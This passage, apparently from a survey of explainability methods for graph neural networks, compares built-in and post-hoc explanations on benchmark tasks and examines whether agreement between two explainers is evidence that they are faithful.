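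The accuracy of a network also affects how good its explanations look. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) tested explainers on several network architectures, using 50,000 molecules and seven tasks in which known atoms determine the label, such as detecting boron or counting rings. On the hardest task, detecting compounds that interfere with drug screening, the networks that predicted better also tended to get explanations that matched the known atoms better. So if a built-in explanation beats a post-hoc explanation of a less accurate network, the difference in accuracy may account for part of its lead.

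Their main results cover nine post-hoc methods on one kind of network, a GIN, which was very accurate on all seven tasks. The results show how weak a post-hoc baseline can be, though they don't include a built-in explanation. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method, reached an average AUROC of 0.84 for the relevant atoms, while GNNExplainer reached 0.54, barely above chance. A second test used molecules without the pattern, where no atom should stand out. GNNExplainer passed it for 69 percent of molecules and guided backpropagation for 41 percent. A map that gives every atom a similar score does well on this test even though it does badly on the first.

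#### B-cos networks

*B-cos GNNs* compares four explanations from three separately trained networks. The B-cos network provides exact node contributions, GSAT provides its learned selection, and GNNExplainer and integrated gradients explain an ordinary GIN. The data include a version of Ba2Motif, digit graphs, and molecules with two halogen atoms attached to a benzene ring. The table first gives the Jaccard score between the nodes in the known pattern and the same number of top-ranked nodes, then the AUROC. Scores are averaged over five training runs.

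| Explanation | Ba2Motif | Halogen molecules | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contributions | 0.84, 0.96 | 0.96, 0.99 | 0.91, 0.99 |
| GSAT selection | 0.57, 0.80 | 0.48, 0.86 | 0.61, 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients on a GIN | 0.54, 0.89 | 0.83, 0.98 | 0.63, 0.92 |
| GNNExplainer on a GIN | 0.57, 0.82 | 0.36, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.64 |

Random selections would have Jaccard scores of about 0.13 on Ba2Motif and 0.09 on the halogen molecules, so even the lowest scores on those two datasets are well above chance. The B-cos network scores highest on all three datasets, but built-in explanations don't always beat post-hoc ones. Integrated gradients, a post-hoc method, beats the built-in explanations of GSAT by a wide margin on the halogen molecules and roughly ties with them on the other two datasets.

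The B-cos network's lead may come from what it learned as well as from how its explanations are extracted. In B-cos networks, the setting $B$ controls how closely a unit's weights must align with its input before the unit responds strongly. As $B$ rose from 1 to 3, the AUROC of the explanations rose steadily on the synthetic data, approaching 1. *B-cos GNNs* suggests that stronger alignment guides the network towards the true motif. If so, the GIN's explanations might match the motif less well partly because the GIN relies on it less. On the digits, the B-cos network was also more accurate than the GIN, at 93 percent compared with 90.

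*B-cos GNNs* acknowledges that both scores measure plausibility and bases its claim of faithfulness on the exact sums instead. Testing whether GNNExplainer recovers those sums would require running it on the B-cos network.

#### AMIGA

AMIGA, the additive model in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, gives each node three contributions: one from its features, one from the small subgraphs it belongs to, and one from the interaction between them. The paper scored AMIGA's explanations on two regression tasks with house-shaped subgraphs planted in the graphs. The target in BA-Reg 1 is the sum of the node features inside the house, and the target in BA-Reg 2 is the number of houses. GNNExplainer and integrated gradients again explained a separately trained GIN. GNAN is an earlier additive model.

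| Explanation | AUROC, BA-Reg 1 | AUROC, BA-Reg 2 | Average prediction error, BA-Reg 1 | Average prediction error, BA-Reg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIGA | 0.99 | 1.00 | 4.2 | 0.01 |
| GNNExplainer on a GIN | 0.94 | 0.72 | 108.4 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients on a GIN | 0.88 | 0.22 | 108.4 | 0.17 |
| GNAN | 0.71 | 0.45 | 372.1 | 8.87 |

On BA-Reg 1, the GIN's average error was about 26 times AMIGA's, so the two networks can't have been computing the same thing. Yet GNNExplainer came closest to AMIGA on this task. On BA-Reg 2, the GIN's predictions of the number of houses were nearly right, but GNNExplainer did much worse. Integrated gradients scored far below chance, so it usually ranked house nodes below the others. The GIN may have used the background in some way, or the all-zero baseline may have distorted the map. AUROC against the houses can't distinguish these possibilities.

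AMIGA also has an advantage on these tasks. Before training, it searches the training graphs for subgraphs of three to five nodes that occur more often than in randomly rewired graphs, and it gives the model the number of these subgraphs that each node belongs to. The planted houses have five nodes and are likely to be among the subgraphs it finds. GNAN's low scores also show that an additive model with exact contributions can still match the houses poorly.

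Another experiment in the paper is more informative about AMIGA itself because it compares the model's explanations with the rule that generated the data, not just with the location of a motif. The researchers generated 2,000 random graphs whose target value was a sum of known contributions from each node's features, the three-node paths it belonged to, and the interaction between a feature and triangles. AMIGA was trained only on the totals for whole graphs, but its node contributions came within 0.04 to 0.09 of the true ones (root mean square error), where each kind of effect could be as large as about 3. This shows that AMIGA learned the right rule and that the rule can be read from the model, though the researchers did give it the two relevant subgraphs in advance.

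#### SEAL

Musiał and colleagues compared SEAL's fragment contributions with post-hoc explanations of a GIN on the B-XAIC tasks. The table gives AUROCs for the relevant atoms. The last column shows the best of five gradient methods for each task, which favours the post-hoc explanations because the best method varies between tasks.

| Task | SEAL | GNNExplainer on a GIN | Best gradient method on a GIN |
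|---|---|---|---|
| Count rings | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Detect a large ring | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Detect halogens | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Detect phosphorus | 0.99 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Detect boron | 0.88 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Detect indole, a double ring | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Detect screening interference | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SEAL does best on three tasks, roughly ties on two and loses on two. On the large-ring task, SEAL predicted the label better than the GIN did (AUROC 0.99 compared with 0.93), but its contributions ranked the atoms of the large ring below the others more often than not. Either the model relied on something other than the ring, or the contributions did not show what it used. Musiał and colleagues point to the small number of positive examples and the size of the structures involved.

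They also measured faithfulness on two real tasks by masking atoms. One was to predict whether a molecule blocks hERG, a channel that matters for heart safety. When only the top 10 percent of atoms kept their features, SEAL's prediction changed for 9 percent of molecules and the GIN's for 49 percent. The GIN's figure was the same for all six post-hoc methods, so it probably reflects how the GIN responds to heavily masked molecules more than which atoms the explainers chose.

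It is also unclear whether both kinds of explanation were tested the same way. Musiał and colleagues write that they masked input features for every model, but they also say that one advantage of SEAL is that its contributions can be masked directly. Since SEAL's prediction is the sum of its contributions, keeping the largest ones would preserve it much more easily than keeping a few atoms would.

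In a user study, chemists were shown nine explanations, two of them random, for each of 19 molecules and chose the one that best highlighted the atoms that make the molecule soluble. SEAL's explanation was the most popular for 14 molecules. This is strong evidence that SEAL's explanations are plausible, but the chemists could have chosen using their knowledge of chemistry, without knowing anything about the models.

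### How much the set-up matters

GNNExplainer's results vary so much between studies that a built-in method's lead over it is hard to interpret. Its Jaccard score on Ba2Motif, with a GIN in both studies, was 0.25 in Proszewska and Siddharth's experiments and 0.57 in *B-cos GNNs*. That 0.32 difference is larger than the B-cos network's 0.27 lead over GNNExplainer on that data. The two studies generated their graphs separately, gave the nodes different features and used different cutoffs. The scores for integrated gradients were much closer, at 0.50 and 0.54.

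The table lists what each comparison can support.

| Study | Same trained network? | Reference | Unit and measure | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tai and colleagues | Yes, but both explanations are built-in | The model's explanation on a second pass | Edges, difference in scores | Stability of the built-in explanation |
| Proszewska and Siddharth (AIM) | Yes, for methods applied to one network | Known motif | Nodes, Jaccard score | Relative plausibility, and loose limits on overlap |
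| Shin and colleagues (GATT), effect test | Yes | Change in output when an edge's attention changes | Edges, correlation and AUROC | Faithfulness of attention scores for GAT, with weak support for GATv2 |
| Shin and colleagues (GATT), known answers | Yes | House or infection path | Edges, AUROC | Relative plausibility of attention and post-hoc maps |
| Proszewska and colleagues (B-XAIC) | Yes, but the main results are only for post-hoc methods | Known atoms and bonds | Atoms and bonds, AUROC and outliers | Plausibility of post-hoc maps of an accurate network |
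| *B-cos GNNs* | No | Known pattern | Nodes, Jaccard score and AUROC | Plausibility of whole pipelines |
| *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (AMIGA) | No | Planted houses | Nodes, AUROC | Plausibility of whole pipelines |
| Musiał and colleagues (SEAL) | No | Known atoms, masked predictions and chemists' choices | Atoms, AUROC, changed predictions and votes | Plausibility of whole pipelines, with weaker evidence on faithfulness |

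## Does agreement between two explanations show that they are faithful?

Suppose someone compares a GNN's selected block directly with a post-hoc explainer's top nodes and finds a high overlap. It is tempting to conclude that the model used the nodes they share. The argument for this conclusion has three premises:

1. Both explanations concern the same computation.
2. The two methods' errors are independent.
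3. The overlap is greater than chance.

If all three hold, the model probably used the shared nodes. An extractor learns what to select during training, whereas an explainer such as GNNExplainer tests the finished model, so the two may well make different errors. Matching readings from two instruments built on different principles are convincing for the same reason. If both methods pick the same five nodes out of twenty, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a random choice of five would match only once in 15,504 tries on average.

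Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model can have only one ranking of features by importance for a given decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one is unfaithful. Even if this is true, two methods that agree could still be wrong in the same way. It is also doubtful that only one ranking is correct. For the model that recognises a house from either of two parts, gradients and integrated gradients gave different scores because they measure different things, and both were correct.

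### The dispute over attention

Judging explanations by their agreement goes back to a dispute about language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of importance. They trained recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, and compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

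The average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65 on both datasets. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network mixes information between words, so a high weight on one word's state may reflect other words. Message passing mixes information between nodes in the same way.

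Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than attention did with either, which Jain and Wallace counted against attention. But they acknowledged that neither measure is ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. They also computed the gradients with the attention weights held fixed, which leaves out any effect a word has by changing those weights. Strictly, then, the first premise held for the leave-one-out scores but not for the gradients, though both gave similar results.

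In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace looked for different attention weights that barely changed the prediction. For one negative review, the model put most of its attention on the word "waste", but putting most of it on "was" gave the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to this second experiment. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, whereas a real model computes its weights with a component trained alongside the rest. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one explanation of a prediction, but not necessarily the only one.

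They proposed tests that don't require a second explainer. One is to make all the attention weights equal and retrain the model. On the newsgroup posts, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.94 to 0.93. The model hardly needed attention for that task, so the low correlation there is weak evidence about attention in models that do need it. Another test is to give the trained weights to a simpler network that processes each word on its own. In detecting diabetes from hospital notes, this network scored 0.75 with the trained weights, 0.40 with equal weights and 0.50 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered that the alternative weights mostly lacked. On a similar task about anaemia, however, the alternative weights did just as well.

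In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) recommended against judging explanations by whether they agree, a practice they called "agreement as evaluation". They compared attention and five post-hoc explainers on two kinds of language model and five datasets. The average correlation was 0.27 among the explainers and 0.17 between the explainers and attention. The explainers agreed more on a recurrent network (0.43) than on DistilBERT, a small transformer (0.11). If agreement measured quality, at most one of the explainers could be nearly right about DistilBERT.

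Neely and colleagues conclude instead that the practice wrongly assumes there is one ideal ranking, which better methods come closer to. A ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so many rankings may be equally faithful. If two words together reveal a contradiction, for instance, it is unclear which should rank higher. They would accept rank correlation as a test only where the correct ranking is known. Their objection is a good defence of methods that disagree, but high agreement raises a different problem because two methods can share an error.

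### Maps that hardly depend on the model

The first premise clearly fails if the two explanations come from separately trained networks. It also fails if a saliency map mostly reflects the input and would look much the same whatever the model had learned.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from properly trained image classifiers with maps from networks that had random weights or had learned from random labels. Only two of the methods fully passed the test, which required the maps to differ. For an image of a zero, many methods produced a sensible-looking outline of the digit even when the network could do no better than guess. Two such methods would agree only because both trace the image. Chaszczewicz adds that some numerical measures detected differences that the eye missed, and that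 a failure may reflect a particular combination of network and task more than a general flaw in the method.

Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, added a pass threshold to this kind of test. They randomise one layer of a network at a time and require the map's similarity to the original to fall below 0.99, where 1 means identical. The threshold is lenient, and they regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

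The same idea gives a useful control for overlap in GNNs. One can randomise the trained network's weights, recompute both explanations and measure how much they still overlap. If the overlap hardly changes, it came from the graph or the methods and is not evidence of what the model learned.

### Methods with similar formulas

The second premise, that the explainers' errors are independent, is harder to satisfy. Krishna and colleagues found that 22 of the 25 data scientists they interviewed almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had seen them disagree. They also compared six explainers on tabular data, text and images. On the data about criminal defendants, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's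 value. But methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

The formulas explain much of this pattern. For a linear model with output $\sum_i w_i x_i$, plain gradients and SmoothGrad both give feature $i$ the score $w_i$. The other two methods give it $w_i x_i$, if integrated gradients uses a baseline of zero. With weights of 1 and 2 and feature values of 5 and 1, the first pair scores the features 1 and 2, while the second pair scores them 5 and 2. The pairs disagree about which feature matters more, and agreement within either pair is not evidence for its answer.

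Neely and colleagues left closely related methods out of their averages for this reason. For the recurrent network on one set of film reviews, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.97 with Grad-SHAP, which is based on it, and 0.50 with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for altered inputs.

A GNN's own explanation can also be produced in much the same way as a post-hoc one. GSAT and GNNExplainer both learn edge weights by gradient descent, with penalties that hold an edge's weight down unless the edge helps the prediction. If this procedure misses redundant evidence, both explanations may omit it.

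Such overlaps matter because practitioners have no established way to choose between explainers. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 86 percent of responses about resolving disagreements either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or came from people who didn't know what to do. A majority vote would also be a poor rule, because several similar methods could outnumber a single correct one.

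### Hubs, small subgraphs and obvious motifs

Methods with different formulas can still tend to select the same nodes. In the running example, nine of the twenty nodes have three neighbours: nodes 2, 3 and 4 in the house and nodes 7 to 12 in the tree. Suppose the extractor and the explainer each choose five of these nine at random, regardless of what the model used.

| | Five random nodes from all twenty | Five random nodes from the nine |
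|---|---|---|
| Average Jaccard score of the two sets | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Probability of sharing at least three nodes | 0.07 | 0.64 |

If both methods preferred well-connected nodes, the earlier overlap of 0.43 would be quite ordinary. The third premise therefore depends heavily on what counts as chance. To rule out this shared preference, the random sets should contain nodes with as many neighbours as the ones the methods picked. Testing more graphs makes luck a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a shared preference, which would affect every graph.

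Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, compared four explainers on a trained GNN that recognises breast cancer from gene activity, using a network of interacting proteins. They used a ratio to measure how strongly each explainer concentrated importance around four hubs, all well-known cancer genes. The ratio was between 4.4 and 11.2 for integrated gradients, about 2 for plain gradients, between 1.6 and 2.9 for layer-wise relevance propagation (which divides up the output layer by layer back to the input), and below 0.3 for GNNExplainer.

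A bias toward hubs is therefore common but not universal. If integrated gradients and a model's own partition both highlighted a hub, a shared bias could plausibly explain the agreement. It would be a less likely explanation if GNNExplainer and the partition agreed. But these genes do matter in cancer, and the model may really have used them; the concentration of scores around them doesn't show whether it did.

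Both kinds of explanation also tend to be compact, because many self-explainable GNNs penalize large selections and GNNExplainer penalizes large masks. If the model uses a wide area of the graph, both may show only the same small part of it.

Two explanations can also agree because the same researcher tuned both to give the expected answer. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, warn that people can adjust an explainer's settings until its explanations "look right". For example, someone who knows that the dataset contains houses may tune the GNN's size penalty and the explainer's threshold until both explanations highlight the house.

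### Training models so that explainers agree

Researchers have also raised agreement deliberately. Schwarzschild and colleagues added a term to a neural network's training loss that favors correlation between its gradients and integrated gradients. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87 to 96 percent. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the loss, it rose from 56 to 79 percent. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on another dataset.

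They state that consensus doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable, and they checked whether the explanations had become meaningless. They added random features with no predictive value and counted how often at least one of them appeared in an explainer's top five. For LIME on electricity data, the rate fell slightly after consensus training, from 11.8 to 9.1 percent. For SmoothGrad on bank data, it fell from 43.1 percent to under 1 percent. Random rankings of the electricity features would have put at least one in the top five over 98 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the explanations still reflected the models, but it doesn't show that they ranked the useful features correctly.

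Jukić and colleagues raised agreement without rewarding it directly, by penalising excessive similarity between the states of different words in language models. For a recurrent network that classified questions, one such penalty raised the average rank correlation between explainers from 0.37 to 0.77, but on another dataset it lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.52 to 0.48. The large increase is more encouraging than one obtained by optimising for consensus, because the penalty targets the mixing of information that Jain and Wallace blamed for misleading attention weights.

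A developer can also train a GNN to select particular nodes as its own explanation. Azzolin and colleagues did this to produce the bad explanations for their benchmark. On molecules, the selections matched the designated nodes with F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95, and accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of that of normally trained models. Someone who knew which nodes an explainer tends to highlight could train a GNN to select those nodes and get a high overlap. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of anything else once a developer has optimised for it, whether honestly or not.

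### How much agreement should raise confidence

Bayes' rule shows how these problems affect the conclusion. Let $F$ mean that the selected block is faithful and $A$ that the explainer agrees with it. Then

$$P(F\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid F)\,P(F)}{P(A\mid F)\,P(F)+P(A\mid \text{not }F)\,P(\text{not }F)}.$$

Suppose a block is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful before the comparison, and the explainer agrees with a faithful block with probability 0.7. If it agrees with an unfaithful block with probability 0.4, agreement raises the probability of faithfulness from 0.50 to $0.35/0.55=0.64$. If shared causes raise the 0.4 to 0.6, agreement raises the probability of faithfulness to only 0.54. The table adds the previous example's two probabilities of sharing at least three nodes, counting that much overlap as agreement.

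| How the explainer might agree with an unfaithful block | Probability of agreement | Probability of faithfulness after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Luck, choosing among all twenty nodes | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Some shared causes | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Stronger shared causes | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Both methods choose among the nine well-connected nodes | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The values 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6 are illustrative. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities of agreement, so an explainer that agrees with nearly everything provides almost no evidence.

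With a ratio of 0.7 to 0.4, agreement from a second explainer would raise the probability from 0.64 to 0.75 only if its errors are independent of the first explainer's. If the second explainer is a close variant of the first, the probability stays near 0.64.

To estimate the chance that an explainer agrees with an unfaithful block, one could run an explainer on the models that Azzolin and colleagues trained to give bad explanations. The nodes these models select are unfaithful by construction, so counting how often the explainer agrees with the selection would replace the guess of 0.4 with a measurement, at least for that kind of failure.

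### Agreement on an irrelevant node

The coloured graphs from earlier show how an explainer can agree with a degenerate explanation. The model counts red and blue nodes, then selects the green node to signal label 0 to its classifier, or the violet node to signal label 1. Suppose an idealised explainer finds the smallest set of nodes for which the whole model, including the extractor, gives the same answer. The analysis below is derived from the model's rules, not from an experiment.

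In the earlier graph with three red and two blue nodes, the model selects the green node and outputs 0. The Fid− test showed that the green node alone preserves this output. No other single node does, because without the green node the classifier doesn't receive its signal for label 0. The explainer therefore returns the green node, which is also the model's own explanation, so $J=1$.

In a graph with a blue majority, the model selects the violet node and outputs 1. The violet node alone isn't sufficient, because the extractor selects it only when blue nodes outnumber red ones. The smallest sufficient set is the violet node and any one blue node, so $J=1/2$.

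If the two labels are equally common, the average Jaccard score is 0.75, compared with about 0.04 for random sets of the same sizes in 27-node graphs. The overlap is far above chance, and both explanations concern the same trained model, so the first and third premises hold. The second fails because both methods favour the smallest set that works. For label 0, they agree perfectly on a node that is identical in every graph. For label 1, the overlap is lower because the explainer adds a blue node, which is the only hint in either explanation that the model uses blue nodes.

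An explainer does better if it looks for the smallest deletion that switches the answer from 0 to 1. In the first graph, it would delete two red nodes. These don't overlap with the selected green node, so $J=0$, but they reveal more about how the model works than the perfect match did.

GNNExplainer might not find any of these sets. With an edge mask, it couldn't highlight the green node, which has no edges. The derivation shows only that an explainer can meet its objective perfectly and still agree with a misleading explanation.

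### Using an exact explanation to grade the explainer

Agreement is more informative when one of the explanations is exactly right. If a model adds up separate contributions, those contributions are a correct account of its output, and the comparison becomes a test of the post-hoc explainer. Carmichael and Scheirer built such a test for models of the form

$$F(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_{D_j}),$$

where each function $f_j$ uses a known set of features $D_j$. They compared its contributions with those reported by several explainers, including LIME, SHAP, PDP (which averages the model's output over the data while holding a feature fixed) and MAPLE (which fits local linear models with the help of a set of decision trees).

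The two lists of contributions don't always cover the same units. If the model has one joint term for features 1 and 2, it has no separate contribution for either. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add up the explainer's scores for the two features and compare the sum with the joint term. An explainer could score well on this comparison by assigning the whole output to all the features at once, so they also use the Jaccard score to report how closely the units match. In this example, the sets $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ each have a Jaccard score of 0.5 with $\{1,2\}$, so the match is 0.5. Before making these comparisons, they convert the explainers' outputs to a common definition of contribution. For example, they multiply LIME's coefficients by the feature values.

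In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) ran the test on about 2,000 synthetic models and several real datasets. The table shows some of their results. An error of 0 means that the explainer's contributions are proportional to the true ones, and 1 means that the two are unrelated.

| Model and data | SHAP | LIME | MAPLE | PDP |
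|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive curves, Boston house prices | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Additive curves, home credit | 0.003 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| Additive neural network, criminal defendants | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| Image network, handwritten digits | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

SHAP was the most accurate, but on the synthetic models every explainer's errors grew with the number of features and interactions. Some errors on the real data would have serious consequences. One neural network predicted Boston house prices partly from the proportion of Black residents. MAPLE missed this effect and LIME captured only its average, while SHAP recovered it reasonably well.

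Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a nuanced "no". They argue that we shouldn't expect an explainer that does badly on these models to do well on ordinary neural networks, which have more interactions. In an earlier paper, they also warn that the test can expose a bad explainer but can't prove that an explainer is faithful for all models.

For GNNs, the exact contributions of a B-cos network or SEAL could serve as the standard. With SEAL, one would add up the explainer's atom scores within each fragment, because the model's contributions are exact only for whole fragments. The two methods would also have to use the same rule for crediting information that moves between fragments, or a correct explainer could score poorly. The selected block of a model such as GSAT can't serve as the standard, because it may be unfaithful.

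## What partial agreement can mean

Most comparisons will show partial agreement. Low overlap can mean that one explanation is wrong, but two correct explanations can also have few or no nodes in common.

### Two houses, one of them enough

Suppose the running example has a second house, nodes 21 to 25, attached to leaf 20. A model predicts "house" whenever the graph contains at least one complete house. Its selected block is the first house, and the explainer's top five nodes form the second, so $J=0$.

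Either house alone preserves the model's answer, so each explanation is sufficient. Neither is necessary, because the answer changes only if both houses are deleted. Someone who tested the explanations by deleting one house at a time would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model used neither.

Azzolin and colleagues (2025) describe such cases with prime implicants, which are parts of the graph that guarantee the answer whatever else remains and contain nothing superfluous. Here each house is a prime implicant. They prove that an explanation is fully sufficient exactly when it contains a prime implicant, and has some necessity exactly when it overlaps all of them. The first house doesn't overlap the second, so its necessity is zero. The two roofs together would have some necessity, because deleting them breaks both houses, but they would be far from sufficient.

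To detect the redundancy, one can delete the two explanations, $A$ and $B$, separately and then together:

$$I(A,B)=f(G)-f(G\setminus A)-f(G\setminus B)+f(G\setminus(A\cup B)).$$

If $f$ is the probability of "house", the result is $1-1-1+0=-1$. A negative value means the two parts can replace each other, and zero means their effects add up.

If each method picked one of the two houses at random, the average Jaccard score over many such graphs would be 0.5, but every individual score would be 0 or 1. This split would be visible in a histogram but not in the average. Comparisons with a known motif have the same problem, which Faber and colleagues call redundant evidence, as *GNNInterpreter* notes.

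Real data seem to contain a lot of redundant evidence. In *GNNX-BENCH*, a benchmark of GNN explainers, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) deleted the explanations from the graphs and trained a new GNN on what was left. The new GNN could perform about as well as the original. This is evidence of redundancy in the data, but the new network may have learned from evidence that the original ignored. Only deletions tested on the original network can show whether it could also use the remaining evidence.

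### Different questions and different sizes

Two methods may agree only partly because they produce different kinds of explanation. Kosan and colleagues define a factual explanation as the smallest subgraph that keeps the prediction, and a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change that reverses it. On the Mutagenicity molecules, the counterfactuals from one method, RCExplainer, contained about one edge on average. A one-edge counterfactual can have a Jaccard score of at most 0.1 with a ten-edge factual explanation, even if both are perfect. Testing both methods' explanations for sufficiency and necessity can help check for this difference. If one method's explanations do well only on sufficiency and the other's only on necessity, the methods probably produce different kinds of explanation.

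Evidence against a prediction causes a similar mismatch. *MEGAN* (2022) introduced a graph attention network that separately explains the evidence that raises the output and the evidence that lowers it. When a graph contained both kinds of motif, methods that give a single explanation often highlighted only one. Suppose a graph contains a five-node house that adds 3 to a model's score and a separate five-node ring that subtracts 1. A partition that selects every influential group would include all ten nodes, while an explainer that looks only for supporting evidence would highlight the five in the house, for a Jaccard score of 0.5. Deleting the ring would raise the score from 2 to 3, which shows that the explainer left it out because it counts against the prediction.

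A difference in size can also lower the overlap by itself. If the model selects the whole house and the explainer selects only the triangle, the Jaccard score is 0.6, the highest possible for sets of five and three nodes. Having the explainer select five nodes tests whether size was the only difference. The score rises to 1 if it adds the bottom corners of the house, but drops to 0.43 if it adds nodes 9 and 13, which shows that size wasn't the only difference.

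This check can penalize an explainer that selects only enough nodes to preserve the prediction. If three nodes are enough, the order of the other seventeen may be arbitrary, so the overlap at the explainer's original size is worth reporting too. Larger sets aren't always better, either. Kosan and colleagues found that adding edges to PGExplainer's explanations on one set of molecules sometimes made them less sufficient, because an edge's effect depends on which edges are already there.

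### Interaction and context

Some nodes matter only in combination with others. Suppose a model gives "house" a probability of 0.9 if the graph contains a house and leaf 20 has a special mark, and 0.1 otherwise. Neither part has any effect when a method adds it alone to an empty graph, but both appear essential when a method deletes them one at a time from the full graph. The model's partition might show only the house, while the explainer includes the leaf. The formula above gives $0.9-0.1-0.1+0.1=0.8$, and a positive value means that the parts' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

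An explainer may also highlight a node outside the selected block because message passing has already carried the node's information into the block. One of the earlier classifiers output "house" if the house's pooled feature exceeded 17. After one round of message passing, that feature is 18, including one unit from leaf 13. Setting the tree's pooled feature to zero has no effect, so the partition correctly shows that the classifier uses only the house's pooled feature. But deleting leaf 13 from the input lowers that feature to 17 and changes the answer, so an explainer that highlights leaf 13 is also correct.

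Two interventions can identify such context nodes. The first deletes a node before message passing, and the second restores it and discards only its final state. If only the first changes the answer, the node's information travelled through other nodes.

Context can also inflate the model's own explanation, as the second-pass experiments by Tai and colleagues suggested. If the scores of partition-only nodes drop sharply on a second pass, those nodes may have been in the block only because of their surroundings.

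### How well the explainer agrees with itself

An explainer that changes its answer on every run cannot agree consistently with anything. Kosan and colleagues ran several explainers on the same trained GCN with three random seeds and compared the top ten edges. They also compared the GCN's explanations with those of three other architectures. The table averages their Jaccard scores for GNNExplainer and RCExplainer, which learns from many graphs to pick edges whose removal matters. The chance level is calculated for two random sets of ten edges in a graph of average size.

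| Dataset | Edges per graph | Chance | GNNExplainer: new seed | GNNExplainer: other architecture | RCExplainer: new seed | RCExplainer: other architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Mutag | 20 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
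| AIDS | 16 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

GNNExplainer's score of 0.80 on AIDS is less reassuring than it looks, because the molecules are so small that random sets would score more than 0.40. On IMDB-B, an overlap of 0.18 with a model's partition would be as high as GNNExplainer's overlap with itself.

Self-overlap is a practical ceiling, though not a strict one. A block that lies "between" the explainer's runs can match them better than they match each other. By the triangle inequality, the average overlap with a fixed block can't exceed

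$$\frac{1+J_{\text{self}}}{2},$$

where $J_{\text{self}}$ is the average Jaccard score between pairs of runs. For GNNExplainer on IMDB-B the limit is 0.59.

An explainer can have low self-overlap because a graph has several good explanations. Kosan and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's explanations changed between runs while their sufficiency stayed about the same, and concluded that there were several explanations of similar quality. In the graph with two houses, an explainer that picked a house at random would have an average self-overlap of 0.5 even though every run was correct. Testing each run's explanation for sufficiency can distinguish this kind of variation from random error.

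Self-overlap also depends on the measure. The stability score in *Measuring What Matters* compares whole maps, after scaling each to the same length, so the generally high stability it reports for various widely used explainers doesn't necessarily conflict with GNNExplainer's low scores in the table. Suppose 100 edges all have scores near 0.5, with independent random variation of about 0.05 in each run. The stability score would be about 0.93, while the top ten edges would overlap only by chance, at about 0.06. Self-overlap should therefore be measured with the same cutoff and score as the comparison with the partition.

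Adding an alignment term can reduce the noise. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, the top six edges from two runs of GNNExplainer on a dataset of trees and grids differed by an average distance of 4.39 without the term and 2.13 with it. But consistency alone is not evidence of faithfulness. *GRAFT* (2026), which selects important features for a whole GNN, compared its method with one that picks features by frequency without using the model. The frequency method had a perfect Jaccard score of 1.00 across seeds.

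Three runs are enough to notice severe noise but not to measure it well. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) warns that a standard deviation from three seeds gives only an order of magnitude. If the scores are normally distributed, the typical error of that standard deviation is about half its value with three runs and about a quarter with ten.

### Retraining the model and randomising its weights

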